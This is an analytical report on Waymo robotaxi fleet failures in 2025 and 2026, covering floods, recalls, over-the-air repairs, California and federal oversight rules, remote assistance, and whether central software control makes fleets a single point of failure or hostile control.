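Far fewer cars are documented in the storm of 18 November 2026. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped on Oak Street at Cole, in front of water spouting from manholes, and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also mentions reports of several stalled Waymos on Oak Street. The Machine Record lists a disabled Waymo at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. A third was carrying Edward Frazer from North Beach to Mission Bay. It pulled over at least ten times in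 an hour and a half, and eventually he could not reach customer support. That makes three identified cars and an unknown number of others, probably not dozens.

Water caused all of these stops, but in different ways. The car at Oak and Cole seems to have been stopped by its software, since Julia Daniel, who filmed it, described its lane as the shallowest of the flooded ones. A careful human driver might well have gone through. The car on Bayshore may have had water damage, though no published account confirms this. Frazer's car pulled over and then tried again, which is roughly what Smith wants. It blocked less traffic as a result, but the trip became almost useless to the passenger.

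Stopping was a defensible response to the flood. At about 10:35 a.m., firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in the water at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards, and the flood reportedly reached about three feet in part of the Mission District. Waymo's cars had made the opposite error earlier in the year, when a software fault led them to drive into deeply flooded streets in San Antonio (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). The company may have since made the software more cautious about water, which would help explain what happened on Oak Street, but it has not said so.

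A car that can't judge the depth of the water has no good choice on a flooded street, so the best time to act is before it gets there. On 18 November, Waymo paused service only after cars had become stuck. Before the next storms, it paused all San Francisco service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, with no end date, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Smith had told ABC7 in July that keeping the cars away can work for a short time but not permanently, because a janitor still needs to get home at night and an emergency room technician still needs to reach the hospital. A precautionary pause will do more harm as more people come to depend on robotaxis for such trips.

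## Repairing and restricting a whole fleet at once

Pausing Waymo's San Francisco service on 23 November 2026 took only one decision. Mayor Daniel Lurie said on the Sunday night that Waymo had agreed to the pause, as St. Clair reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026), and it took effect a few hours later. A company that owns all its cars and controls their software can also repair them remotely. A repair can therefore reach the whole fleet, just as a fault can, but this does not necessarily mean that the two cancel out.

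### Suspension, limits and new software

A company can act on every car by suspending service, by narrowing the operating limits or by changing the driving software.

Suspending service is the quickest way to restrict a whole fleet. The servers stop accepting bookings, and the cars' software doesn't change. On 18 November 2026, Waymo announced in its app that service was suspended in San Francisco, on the Peninsula and in the South Bay, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Cars already on the street still have to get off it. Amy Gutierrez's Waymo stopped that day on Fell Street at Masonic Avenue, and support specialists needed half an hour to get it into the right lane, according to her account in a San Francisco Chronicle report excerpted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's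 Streets Flooded* (2026).

The company can narrow the cars' operating limits, which keeps the service running but excludes some roads, hours or kinds of weather. It can do this with a new map or setting, sometimes within a day. The limits help only if someone can predict where the hazard will be.

New driving software changes how a car responds to the hazard wherever it occurs. This fix usually takes the longest, because engineers have to find the cause, write a correction and check that it doesn't introduce new mistakes.

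### Recalling cars that nobody has to bring back

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who make an appointment for a dealer to replace the part, though some never bring their cars in. Waymo owns all the cars affected by its flooded-road recall, so it entered "No Owners" and "No Dealers" in the notification-date fields of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

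Once Waymo's Safety Board has decided on a recall, federal rules give the company five working days to send NHTSA a report on the defect, the number of units, the risk, the chronology and the remedy. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reproduces a statement in which Waymo called the flood recall "voluntary", meaning that NHTSA had not ordered it. The law still requires a company to report a safety defect once it has concluded that its product has one.

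Waymo estimated that all 3,791 units had the defect. The share can be much lower for a mechanical part, because a crack, for example, may affect only one batch. Here, as in Cruise's recall, every copy of the software had the same design fault, although Waymo's chronology lists only one event.

Much of the recall procedure is written for products that customers have bought. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), its reply to Waymo, NHTSA included its usual reminder to submit a draft letter to owners and asked for eight quarterly progress reports, starting after the quarter in which purchasers receive notice. Waymo's cars have no purchasers, and NHTSA did not explain when the reports should begin.

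A robotaxi recall is therefore mainly a form of disclosure. It gives the public a dated account of the fault and gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check. The repair may already be finished by then. Waymo had updated every car 15 days before its Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall of December 2025.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be impassable, and the car slowed down but drove on. Waymo's chronology ends there. According to Claims Journal (2026), the water swept the car into a creek. On faster roads, the software could slow the car for such water without stopping it.

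The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict the whole fleet at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April, and Waymo reported it to NHTSA on 1 May.

Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) described the remedy as an over-the-air software fix for the entire fleet, but noted that Waymo had so far imposed only interim constraints. The final fix did not exist yet, and nothing in the filing indicates that cars under the interim constraints would have responded differently to deep water.

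This is easy to miss because Waymo defined the recalled product as the ADS before the "operational changes made on April 20, 2026". A car with the new limits no longer matched that description, even if it would still have driven into a flooded road that the limits had failed to close. But in its letter of 11 May, NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy.

The interim limits failed in Atlanta on 20 May, exactly a month after Waymo imposed them, when another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road during a storm and got stuck. A car carrying a passenger named Knudsen got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

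Waymo told AJC that the streets had flooded before a flash flood advisory went out, and that its weather monitoring used such alerts as only one input. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows the weakness of the remedy, since limits based on warnings can't keep cars off a road that floods without one. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main. No weather control would help in that case, so the car itself would have to stop.

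Waymo then went back to suspending service. By 21 May it had stopped operating in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been closed since late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Four days later, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) counted six cities. The long closure in San Antonio suggests that Waymo did not trust the new limits there even before they failed in Atlanta. Waymo was also working on software to detect flooded roads better, Tolomia reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026).

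Waymo does not appear to have published the amended report or a final remedy since. Its cars stopped in front of floodwater in San Francisco that November, but this doesn't show whether it has a final remedy. The recall concerned faster roads, and the old software may always have stopped for water on city streets. The Chronicle reported that a Waymo stopped on Oak Street forced other drivers to steer into deeper water to get around it.

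### From the event to the restriction and the repair

The table gives the time from the first known event in each episode. Where the repair time is a range, it runs from the first car updated to the last.

| Episode | First known event | Time to restriction | Time to software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise pedestrian crash | 2 October 2023 | 22 days in California, 24 days nationwide | Within 36 days, in test cars only |
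| Towed pickup in Phoenix | 11 December 2023 | None reported | 9 to 32 days |
| Honking in the parking lot | About 28 July 2024 | A cul-de-sac only, after the first update | About 16 days, then a second update by day 22 |
| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None reported | 44 to 56 days |
| San Francisco blackout | 20 December 2025 | About 6 hours | Within 41 days |
| Closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | At least 9 days, then again after 38 | 66 to 79 days |
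| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Same day | No final remedy published |
| Freeway closure near Burlingame | 5 November 2026 | 6 days | None reported by early December |

(For the last row, a Waymo spokesperson dated the nationwide suspension of freeway rides to Wednesday 11 November, the day of the DMV's order, in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).)

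The intervals are not strictly comparable, because a company may not learn of the first event until later. Waymo, for example, realized only later that the event of 22 September 2025 was its first known school-bus case. Even so, a restriction usually came well before a repair. Waymo acted fastest after a blackout that stopped hundreds of cars and a flood that carried one away, and more slowly when the first event was one car missing a sign. Cruise took more than three weeks to act even after a serious injury, because its managers decided against grounding the fleet.

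Finding a fault and deciding to correct it usually takes longer than sending out the software. According to the school-bus filing that Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 10 December 2025, 38 days passed between the first event and the decision to send a correction. The first cars received it six days after the decision, and the last cars 12 days after the first. Over-the-air updates save owners the time of a garage visit, but they don't help engineers notice a pattern or find its cause.

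Waymo also deliberately spreads its updates over days or weeks, and it described the school-bus rollout as incremental. This gives engineers a chance to catch a bad update before it reaches every car. New limits on where the cars can drive need less caution because they keep the cars off roads where they might make mistakes.

### Does central repair make up for central failure?

It does for some failures. Suppose 4,000 cars share a defect that causes one incident every 25 days across the fleet. If the company repairs them all on day 56, it should expect about two incidents. Now suppose the cars have private owners, who start bringing them in on day 56, and half of the remaining cars get the repair every 90 days. The same defect would then cause about five more incidents before it died out. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 56 days, which come from the school-bus case.)

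The advantage of repairing a whole fleet at once depends on incidents coming one at a time. In the December blackout, Waymo's cars had 1,593 stoppage events within 11 hours. The new blackout setting may prevent a repeat, but it came weeks later. When many cars fail together, only a restriction is fast enough to help, and cars that are already stuck may be unable to carry it out.

Central updates can also cause the fault. Certain features made Waymo's cars drive on to get out of a school bus's way, but apparently only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted the intentions of other road users. Most of Waymo's cars had the release by mid-September, and the first known event followed within about a week, when a car slowed to 5 mph beside a bus before driving on. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which had received both the defect and the later correction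 through central updates.

The staged rollout had not revealed the fault. Perhaps the first cars to get the software met too few school buses, since the rollout began during or soon after the summer holidays.

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, three days before it updated the final cars. At the earlier rate of about one every four days, five more would have followed by the date of the filing. Unless the paperwork was just delayed, their absence is fair evidence that the update removed this fault. But Waymo counted only the citations it had traced to this fault, so the count does not show whether cars still passed school buses for other reasons. There probably were other reasons, because the same update included other improvements to the cars' behaviour near school buses.

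NHTSA evidently had doubts about the update, because it opened a recall query a year later, in November 2026. The query suggests that cars continued to pass stopped buses, but it doesn't establish how often or why. Waymo could answer much of this by publishing all such violations since 17 November 2025 and the number of buses its cars stopped for correctly.

Of the other repairs, the correction for towed vehicles and the second honking update seem to have worked, but the first honking update did not. Three cars also drove into a freeway closure about four months after Waymo had updated the whole fleet to prevent this.

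Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison is useful for judging how dangerous the fault was but less useful for judging the repair, because a working fix should stop nearly all the cars from making the mistake, however often human drivers make it.

### What public bodies can order

Local emergency officials in California can also restrict where a fleet drives by issuing geofencing directives, which are electronic messages that close an area to driverless cars. They have had this power since 1 July 2026, when the emergency provisions of new DMV rules took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The company must direct its fleet to leave the area within two minutes of receiving a directive, according to California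 DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override.

These limits are strict compared with Waymo's response during the December 2025 blackout, when city dispatchers spent most of their calls to its hotline on hold. But the two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars, which cannot leave if they have lost their connection, have a flat battery or are behind other stuck cars. The rules were three days old when dozens of Waymos got stuck in the crowds of 4 July 2026. A directive that day would have been most useful before the roads filled up.

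A company that breaks the rules on directives may face permit restrictions or suspension, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Police can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices are for moving violations, so they are better suited to a single car running a red light than to forty stopped cars.

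California has since added fines through Senate Bill 1246, which lets local authorities penalise a company by up to $10,000 when its cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The bill also requires better operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) gives the same 30-minute threshold. Only one of the three fire department cases in the blackout, the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, clearly points to an obstruction of that length. The fine may do more to encourage companies to keep recovery crews nearby than to deter short stops.

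In July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA told driverless car developers to present solutions by the end of that month for cars that drive into emergency scenes or block ambulances, according to *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026).

### Emergency plans and stoppage data

The CPUC has been considering new rules for driverless passenger service since August 2025, in rulemaking R.25-08-013. After the blackout, it asked the companies and the city what had happened and what it should change.

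In a February 2026 filing by SFMTA, San Francisco proposed that the CPUC and the DMV require each company to have an emergency operations plan suited to the size of its fleet. Companies would have to consult city agencies on the drafts and update the plans as their fleets or service areas grow. If asked, they would also have to rehearse the plans with the agencies, first in tabletop exercises and in some cases on the road. The city wants this to be mandatory because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending.

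SFMTA proposed that the requirements grow in proportion to the fleet. That may not be enough to address blocked streets. In the earlier example with two ambulance routes, ten times as many stopped cars made it about 25 times as likely that both routes were blocked.

The city also asked for the number, duration and location of stoppages. Planners often base tabletop exercises on past emergencies, and without these details they can't reconstruct which junctions the cars blocked on 20 December or for how long. Waymo sends detailed data to the CPUC but claims it is confidential, so the city's emergency planners can't see it. SFMTA asked the commission to act as soon as possible to reject such claims for stops on public roads. It fears another dispute like the one with ride-hailing companies, which have litigated similar claims for more than a decade.

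Waymo had set out its objections two weeks earlier, in its answers to the commission's questions. It said the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address, because its cars had handled most dark signals and it had already made improvements. It also pointed to its round-the-clock incident team. It wanted to keep the existing process for data, in which a company claims confidentiality for particular information and gives its reasons. It called a general list of public and confidential data unnecessary, "time consuming and inefficient", and argued that any such list should not apply to data it had already submitted.

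Waymo added that voluntarily releasing the blackout figures did not waive its claims to any other stoppage data. It also opposed a required response time for customer support because staffing needs change as a fleet grows and the software improves. It asked that established companies report annually instead of quarterly.

Waymo's case against fixed staffing rules is reasonable, because a required number of remote assistants could soon be too high or too low. The blackout setting, for example, cut the number of requests without adding staff. Waymo's case for secrecy is weaker. Anyone on a public street can see a stopped car, and a competitor would learn little from where it stopped and for how long. Complete records might reveal where Waymo's business is busiest, but the company could share them with city planners without publishing every detail. Annual reports would make planning even harder,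 since the city might wait a year for data about a blackout in January.

The rulemaking was apparently still open at the end of June 2026, when a judge hearing a separate complaint about children riding alone in Waymos referred to it as another proceeding that was looking at autonomous vehicles, according to the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2026). Congress could make some of the data public without waiting for California. The AV Safety Data Act, a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that a House subcommittee considered in January, would require companies to publish their driverless mileage and incidents such as unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles, according to SFCTA (2026).

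## Do these episodes show a single point of control?

A company that can repair or halt its whole fleet from one place might also be able to misdirect it from there. Single-point software control means that one system or channel can determine the behaviour of every car in a fleet. The argument that robotaxi fleets are in this state runs as follows:

1. The cars of a fleet share software and services.
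2. A fault in one of these has affected many cars at once.
3. The operator can change every car's behaviour from the centre.
4. Therefore, whoever or whatever commands the centre commands the fleet.

### A shared fault is not a command

Faults in the cars' shared software and services have affected many cars at once, but different episodes involved different shared parts.

| Episode | What the cars shared | What they did |
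|---|---|---|
| Cruise outages, 2022 | A company server | Stopped in the street |
| Honking, 2024 | A rule about reversing cars | Honked and backed up |
| Blackout, December 2025 | A pool of remote staff | Waited at dark signals |
| Freeway closures, 2026 | Driving software | Drove into closed lanes |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | A crowded district | Idled, some until their batteries ran flat |

The episodes exposed several shared weaknesses. More remote staff would have shortened the queue in the blackout but would not have restored Cruise's server, and a better server would not have stopped the honking. Most of these parts belong to a single company, though, and its managers have authority over all of them, so "single point of control" describes the company better than any one machine.

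A shared fault is weaker evidence that someone could command the whole fleet. When Cruise lost contact with all its cars in May 2022, its staff had less control over them than usual. Similarly, a power cut that stops every lift in a building doesn't show that anyone could send them all to the same floor. In most of the large group failures, the cars also stopped because they lacked something, such as a connection, a response or a clear road.

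Stopped cars can still block a city, so the ability to cause a mass stop would be a real power. But nobody chose where the cars stopped, and the outages don't show that anyone could choose where they go or how they drive. Ordinary operation is better evidence of that control, because the company's servers give every car its destinations and its engineers have repeatedly replaced the driving software across the fleet. The argument for a single point of control depends on these facts rather than on the outages. The outages help measure the consequences of a mass stop, such as how quickly streets fill up and how slowly staff clear them.

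All of these episodes were accidents. One deliberate episode in San Francisco did not involve the centre. In *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, Hong (2026) reports that Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. The customers chose the destination but had no influence on the driving, and they needed no special access. People can therefore affect many cars at once without commanding the centre, although commanding it could affect far more.

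The operator's own control is also limited. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus violations NHTSA is now examining came after Waymo's November 2025 update. Being able to update every car apparently did not let Waymo make them all drive as it intended. This limit protects less against misuse than it may seem to, because causing disruption is much easier than making cars drive correctly near every school bus.

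### What remote staff can do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox replied that these staff only advise the car or suggest a path. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can remotely control its trucks on the road.

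| Company | How far remote staff can move a car |
|---|---|
| Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Zoox | They advise, and the car does the driving |
| Waymo | They advise, and a US team could also make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | As a last resort, they can drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Cruise, in 2022 | They could steer a stopped car to the side of the road |

The entry for Cruise is based on Wired's reporting. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal crash database does not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, so it cannot be used to confirm the entry.

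Waymo's creeping tool is for cars stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. With it, a member of the Event Response Team, whose staff all work in the United States, can prompt the car to move a short distance at fixed steering angles. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that, as of February 2026, it had never used the tool outside training.

Other Waymo staff cannot move a car directly, but a car will move if it accepts their advice to do so. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. How much control these staff have in practice therefore depends on how often cars reject their advice.

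A case in Austin shows that a car able to reject remote advice can still follow a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that had its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

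The software requests help when its confidence is low, so it will often lack strong evidence against a wrong answer. It can more reliably reject advice that conflicts with something the car detects clearly, such as a cyclist in the suggested path.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited the Austin case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That criticism is fair. Markey's staff also asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated pictures. Neither seems likely. The agent worked in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences are in the Philippines. The car and the bus were both stationary, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered.

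The inquiry also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad and that average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and began work on a bill to regulate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Remote assistance is a weak way to command a fleet. Waymo's agents give advice only when a car signals for help, and each answer goes to one car. Remote staff had their largest effect on the fleet through a lack of replies during the blackout, when hundreds of cars were waiting for them. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, said afterwards that remote help "may be more critical to safe operation than we know", Axios reported.

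### Why the update channel is stronger

In principle, over-the-air updates are a much stronger form of control than remote assistance. A car can refuse a bad suggestion from a remote agent because its ADS contains rules for doing so, but an update could change those rules. An update also reaches cars that have not requested help, and it stays in force until another one replaces it.

In practice, a change can take longer to reach the whole fleet, because Waymo spreads its software updates over days or weeks. But the company chooses that pace, and it has changed operating limits across the fleet within a day. A staged rollout protects against deliberately harmful changes as well as mistaken ones, but only if nobody can skip the stages.

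Public debate has focused on remote assistance, the weaker channel. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Markey spoke of "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities" in it. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied about the car, "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* quotes both. Even if Peña is right, his answer covers live remote driving, not software changes. In his written question about security, Markey also asked only about the link between the car and the remote staff.

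Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, examined an update channel directly, though in buses with human drivers. It tested a new Chinese bus from Yutong and a three-year-old Dutch one from VDL inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had digital access to its bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics. The VDL bus did not support such updates. According to Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*, someone could in theory use this access to stop the Yutong bus or make it inoperable, though the critical systems had few links to one another.

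Yutong denies that its access amounts to control. It says that the bus operator has to approve each update, and that updates reach only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Even if the buses have both safeguards, neither applies easily to a robotaxi. Waymo both develops the software and operates the cars, so no separate operator has to approve an update. Its updates also have to reach the driving functions, because they are meant to improve the driving.

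### Human traffic jams and the value of a central halt

Human drivers also get stuck together. According to City AM's *Waymo’s Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch*, Waymo said the December blackout had caused gridlock across San Francisco. On this view, critics are blaming software for gridlock that emergencies cause in any traffic.

The objection is right about the jams. An outside event makes human drivers fail together too, so only the additional correlation among robotaxis is evidence against the shared software. Nobody has published the figures needed to measure it. But the objection doesn't affect the argument about control, because human drivers in a jam each decide when to go, and no company can change how they all drive.

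A stronger objection is that central control makes a rapid halt possible. If 4,000 taxi drivers shared a dangerous habit, no one could correct it the same day, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in several states on the day of California's order in November 2026. California's emergency geofencing directives now depend on this ability, and the California DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather in which its cars drive. A robotaxi company in the state therefore cannot give up central command.

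A central halt works only if the control centre can reach the cars and the people there decide to use it. Cruise could not reach its cars during the 2022 outage, and after the pedestrian crash of 2023 its managers waited more than three weeks to halt the fleet. Halting cars also requires much less control over them than updating their software does. A company could let a duty manager clear cars from an area immediately, but require several people to approve any change to how the cars drive. The ability to halt a fleet is a good reason to keep some central control, but not to give all of it to one person or system.

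### Why a good crash rate does not settle the matter

Perhaps the best reason to accept a common driver is that it may drive better than humans do. The most recent evidence is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues. In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years.

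| Area | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher, from very few crashes |

The advantage in San Francisco is less certain than the overall figure because it is based on only 25 crashes. Allowing for chance variation, the crash rate there was roughly 4% to 58% lower. Crashes involving injuries were 81% less frequent overall, partly because about half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

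Car insurers, not Waymo, fund the institute that did the study. The study still depends on Waymo for the number of miles driven, which no federal rule requires the company to publish. The researchers also had to judge from short narratives which crashes people would have reported. Waymo reports a more favourable figure, 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries over 127 million miles, but the company benefits from that result.

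These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on ordinary city streets, but the study excludes freeways and ends a year before the blackout. Even for deaths, 50 million miles is a small sample. The cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

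There is far less evidence about failures of the whole fleet, because that evidence accumulates with time rather than distance. When a fleet drives twice as many miles in a year, researchers get twice as much evidence about ordinary crashes but still only one year of evidence about fleet-wide failures. Waymo has carried the public since 2020 without any known fleet-wide failure that injured many people. At 95% confidence, six years without such a failure are compatible with a true rate as high as one every two years.

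To see how large a failure would have to be to cancel the advantage, suppose Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars, each drives 50,000 miles a year, and the crash rates from the study still hold. Suppose also that a shared fault occasionally makes every car crash once, which is an extreme and purely hypothetical case.

| 1 billion miles a year | Average crashes a year |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4,060 |
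| Robotaxis, no fleet-wide failure | 1,280 |
| Robotaxis, every car crashes once in 20 years | 2,280 |
| Robotaxis, every car crashes once in 7 years | about 4,140 |

Even if every car in the fleet crashed at once every 20 years, robotaxis would have far fewer crashes on average than human drivers. The advantage would disappear only if this happened about every seven years. But at that rate, there would be a 56% chance that no such event would occur during a four-year study, which would then show the full 68% advantage.

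The average also doesn't account for timing. If the 1,200 or so Waymos in the San Francisco area crashed over several years, ambulances could respond to the crashes one at a time, but they couldn't if all the cars crashed in one evening.

None of this makes such a failure likely, and in the largest group failures so far, the cars stopped. Crashes will accumulate too slowly to measure the risk, so evidence about it has to come mainly from how the software is built and how the company controls changes to it.

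### Who has inferred hostile control

Several US officials have argued that whoever controls the software of connected cars could use it to harm the public. The White House warned in *Biden-Harris Administration Takes Action to Address Risks of Autos from China* (February 2024) that connected vehicles "can be piloted or disabled remotely". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the "most catastrophic outcome" as a couple of million cars on the road whose software someone had disabled, according to Asia Financial. On another occasion, she imagined three million Chinese cars in America that Beijing could turn off at the same time, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

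The White House's *Safeguarding America from National Security Risks of Connected Vehicle Technology* (2025) then announced a Commerce Department rule against the sale and import of connected-vehicle hardware and software from China and Russia. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, similarly inferred from Ruter's bus test that over-the-air capabilities make vehicles vulnerable in theory to remote control.

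Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the American account a false narrative. In the United States, Reason argued that China was unlikely to adopt such a "suicidal strategy", and reported the German car industry association's view that not every Chinese component is a threat. Reason's argument about strategy concerns China's motives more than its abilities, since a government could be able to disable cars and never want to.

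These warnings were about foreign suppliers, not stalled robotaxis in San Francisco or Phoenix. Waymo strongly supports the Commerce Department's rule, which also restricts its Chinese competitors. That support makes it harder for Waymo to deny that control of the software matters, but a rule about foreign suppliers is not evidence of whether Waymo's own safeguards are good.

The specialists who commented on the blackout mostly worried about disasters. Philip Koopman called it "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake", according to Axios. But Hong reports that Louay Abdelkader of QNX connected robotaxis with attacks, warning that malicious actors could use AI to find weaknesses faster. QNX sells software to carmakers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The only robotaxi incident in Hong's article is the prank with the 50 orders.

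To get from the accidents to hostile control of a robotaxi fleet, one would need evidence on questions that the accidents cannot answer:

- whether one person or account can send a change to every car, or several people have to approve it independently
- how many cars would receive a harmful change before anyone noticed
- whether each car has safety limits that an update cannot remove
- whether staff could still stop the cars if the central system itself were the problem.

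The case against a foreign government would also need evidence that the government could compel or infiltrate the company. Companies could let independent auditors examine most of the technical questions without publishing details that would help an attacker. Waymo let the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. According to Waymo's letter, the audit covered training, daily operations and cybersecurity. The letter doesn't mention a similar audit of the channel that updates the cars.
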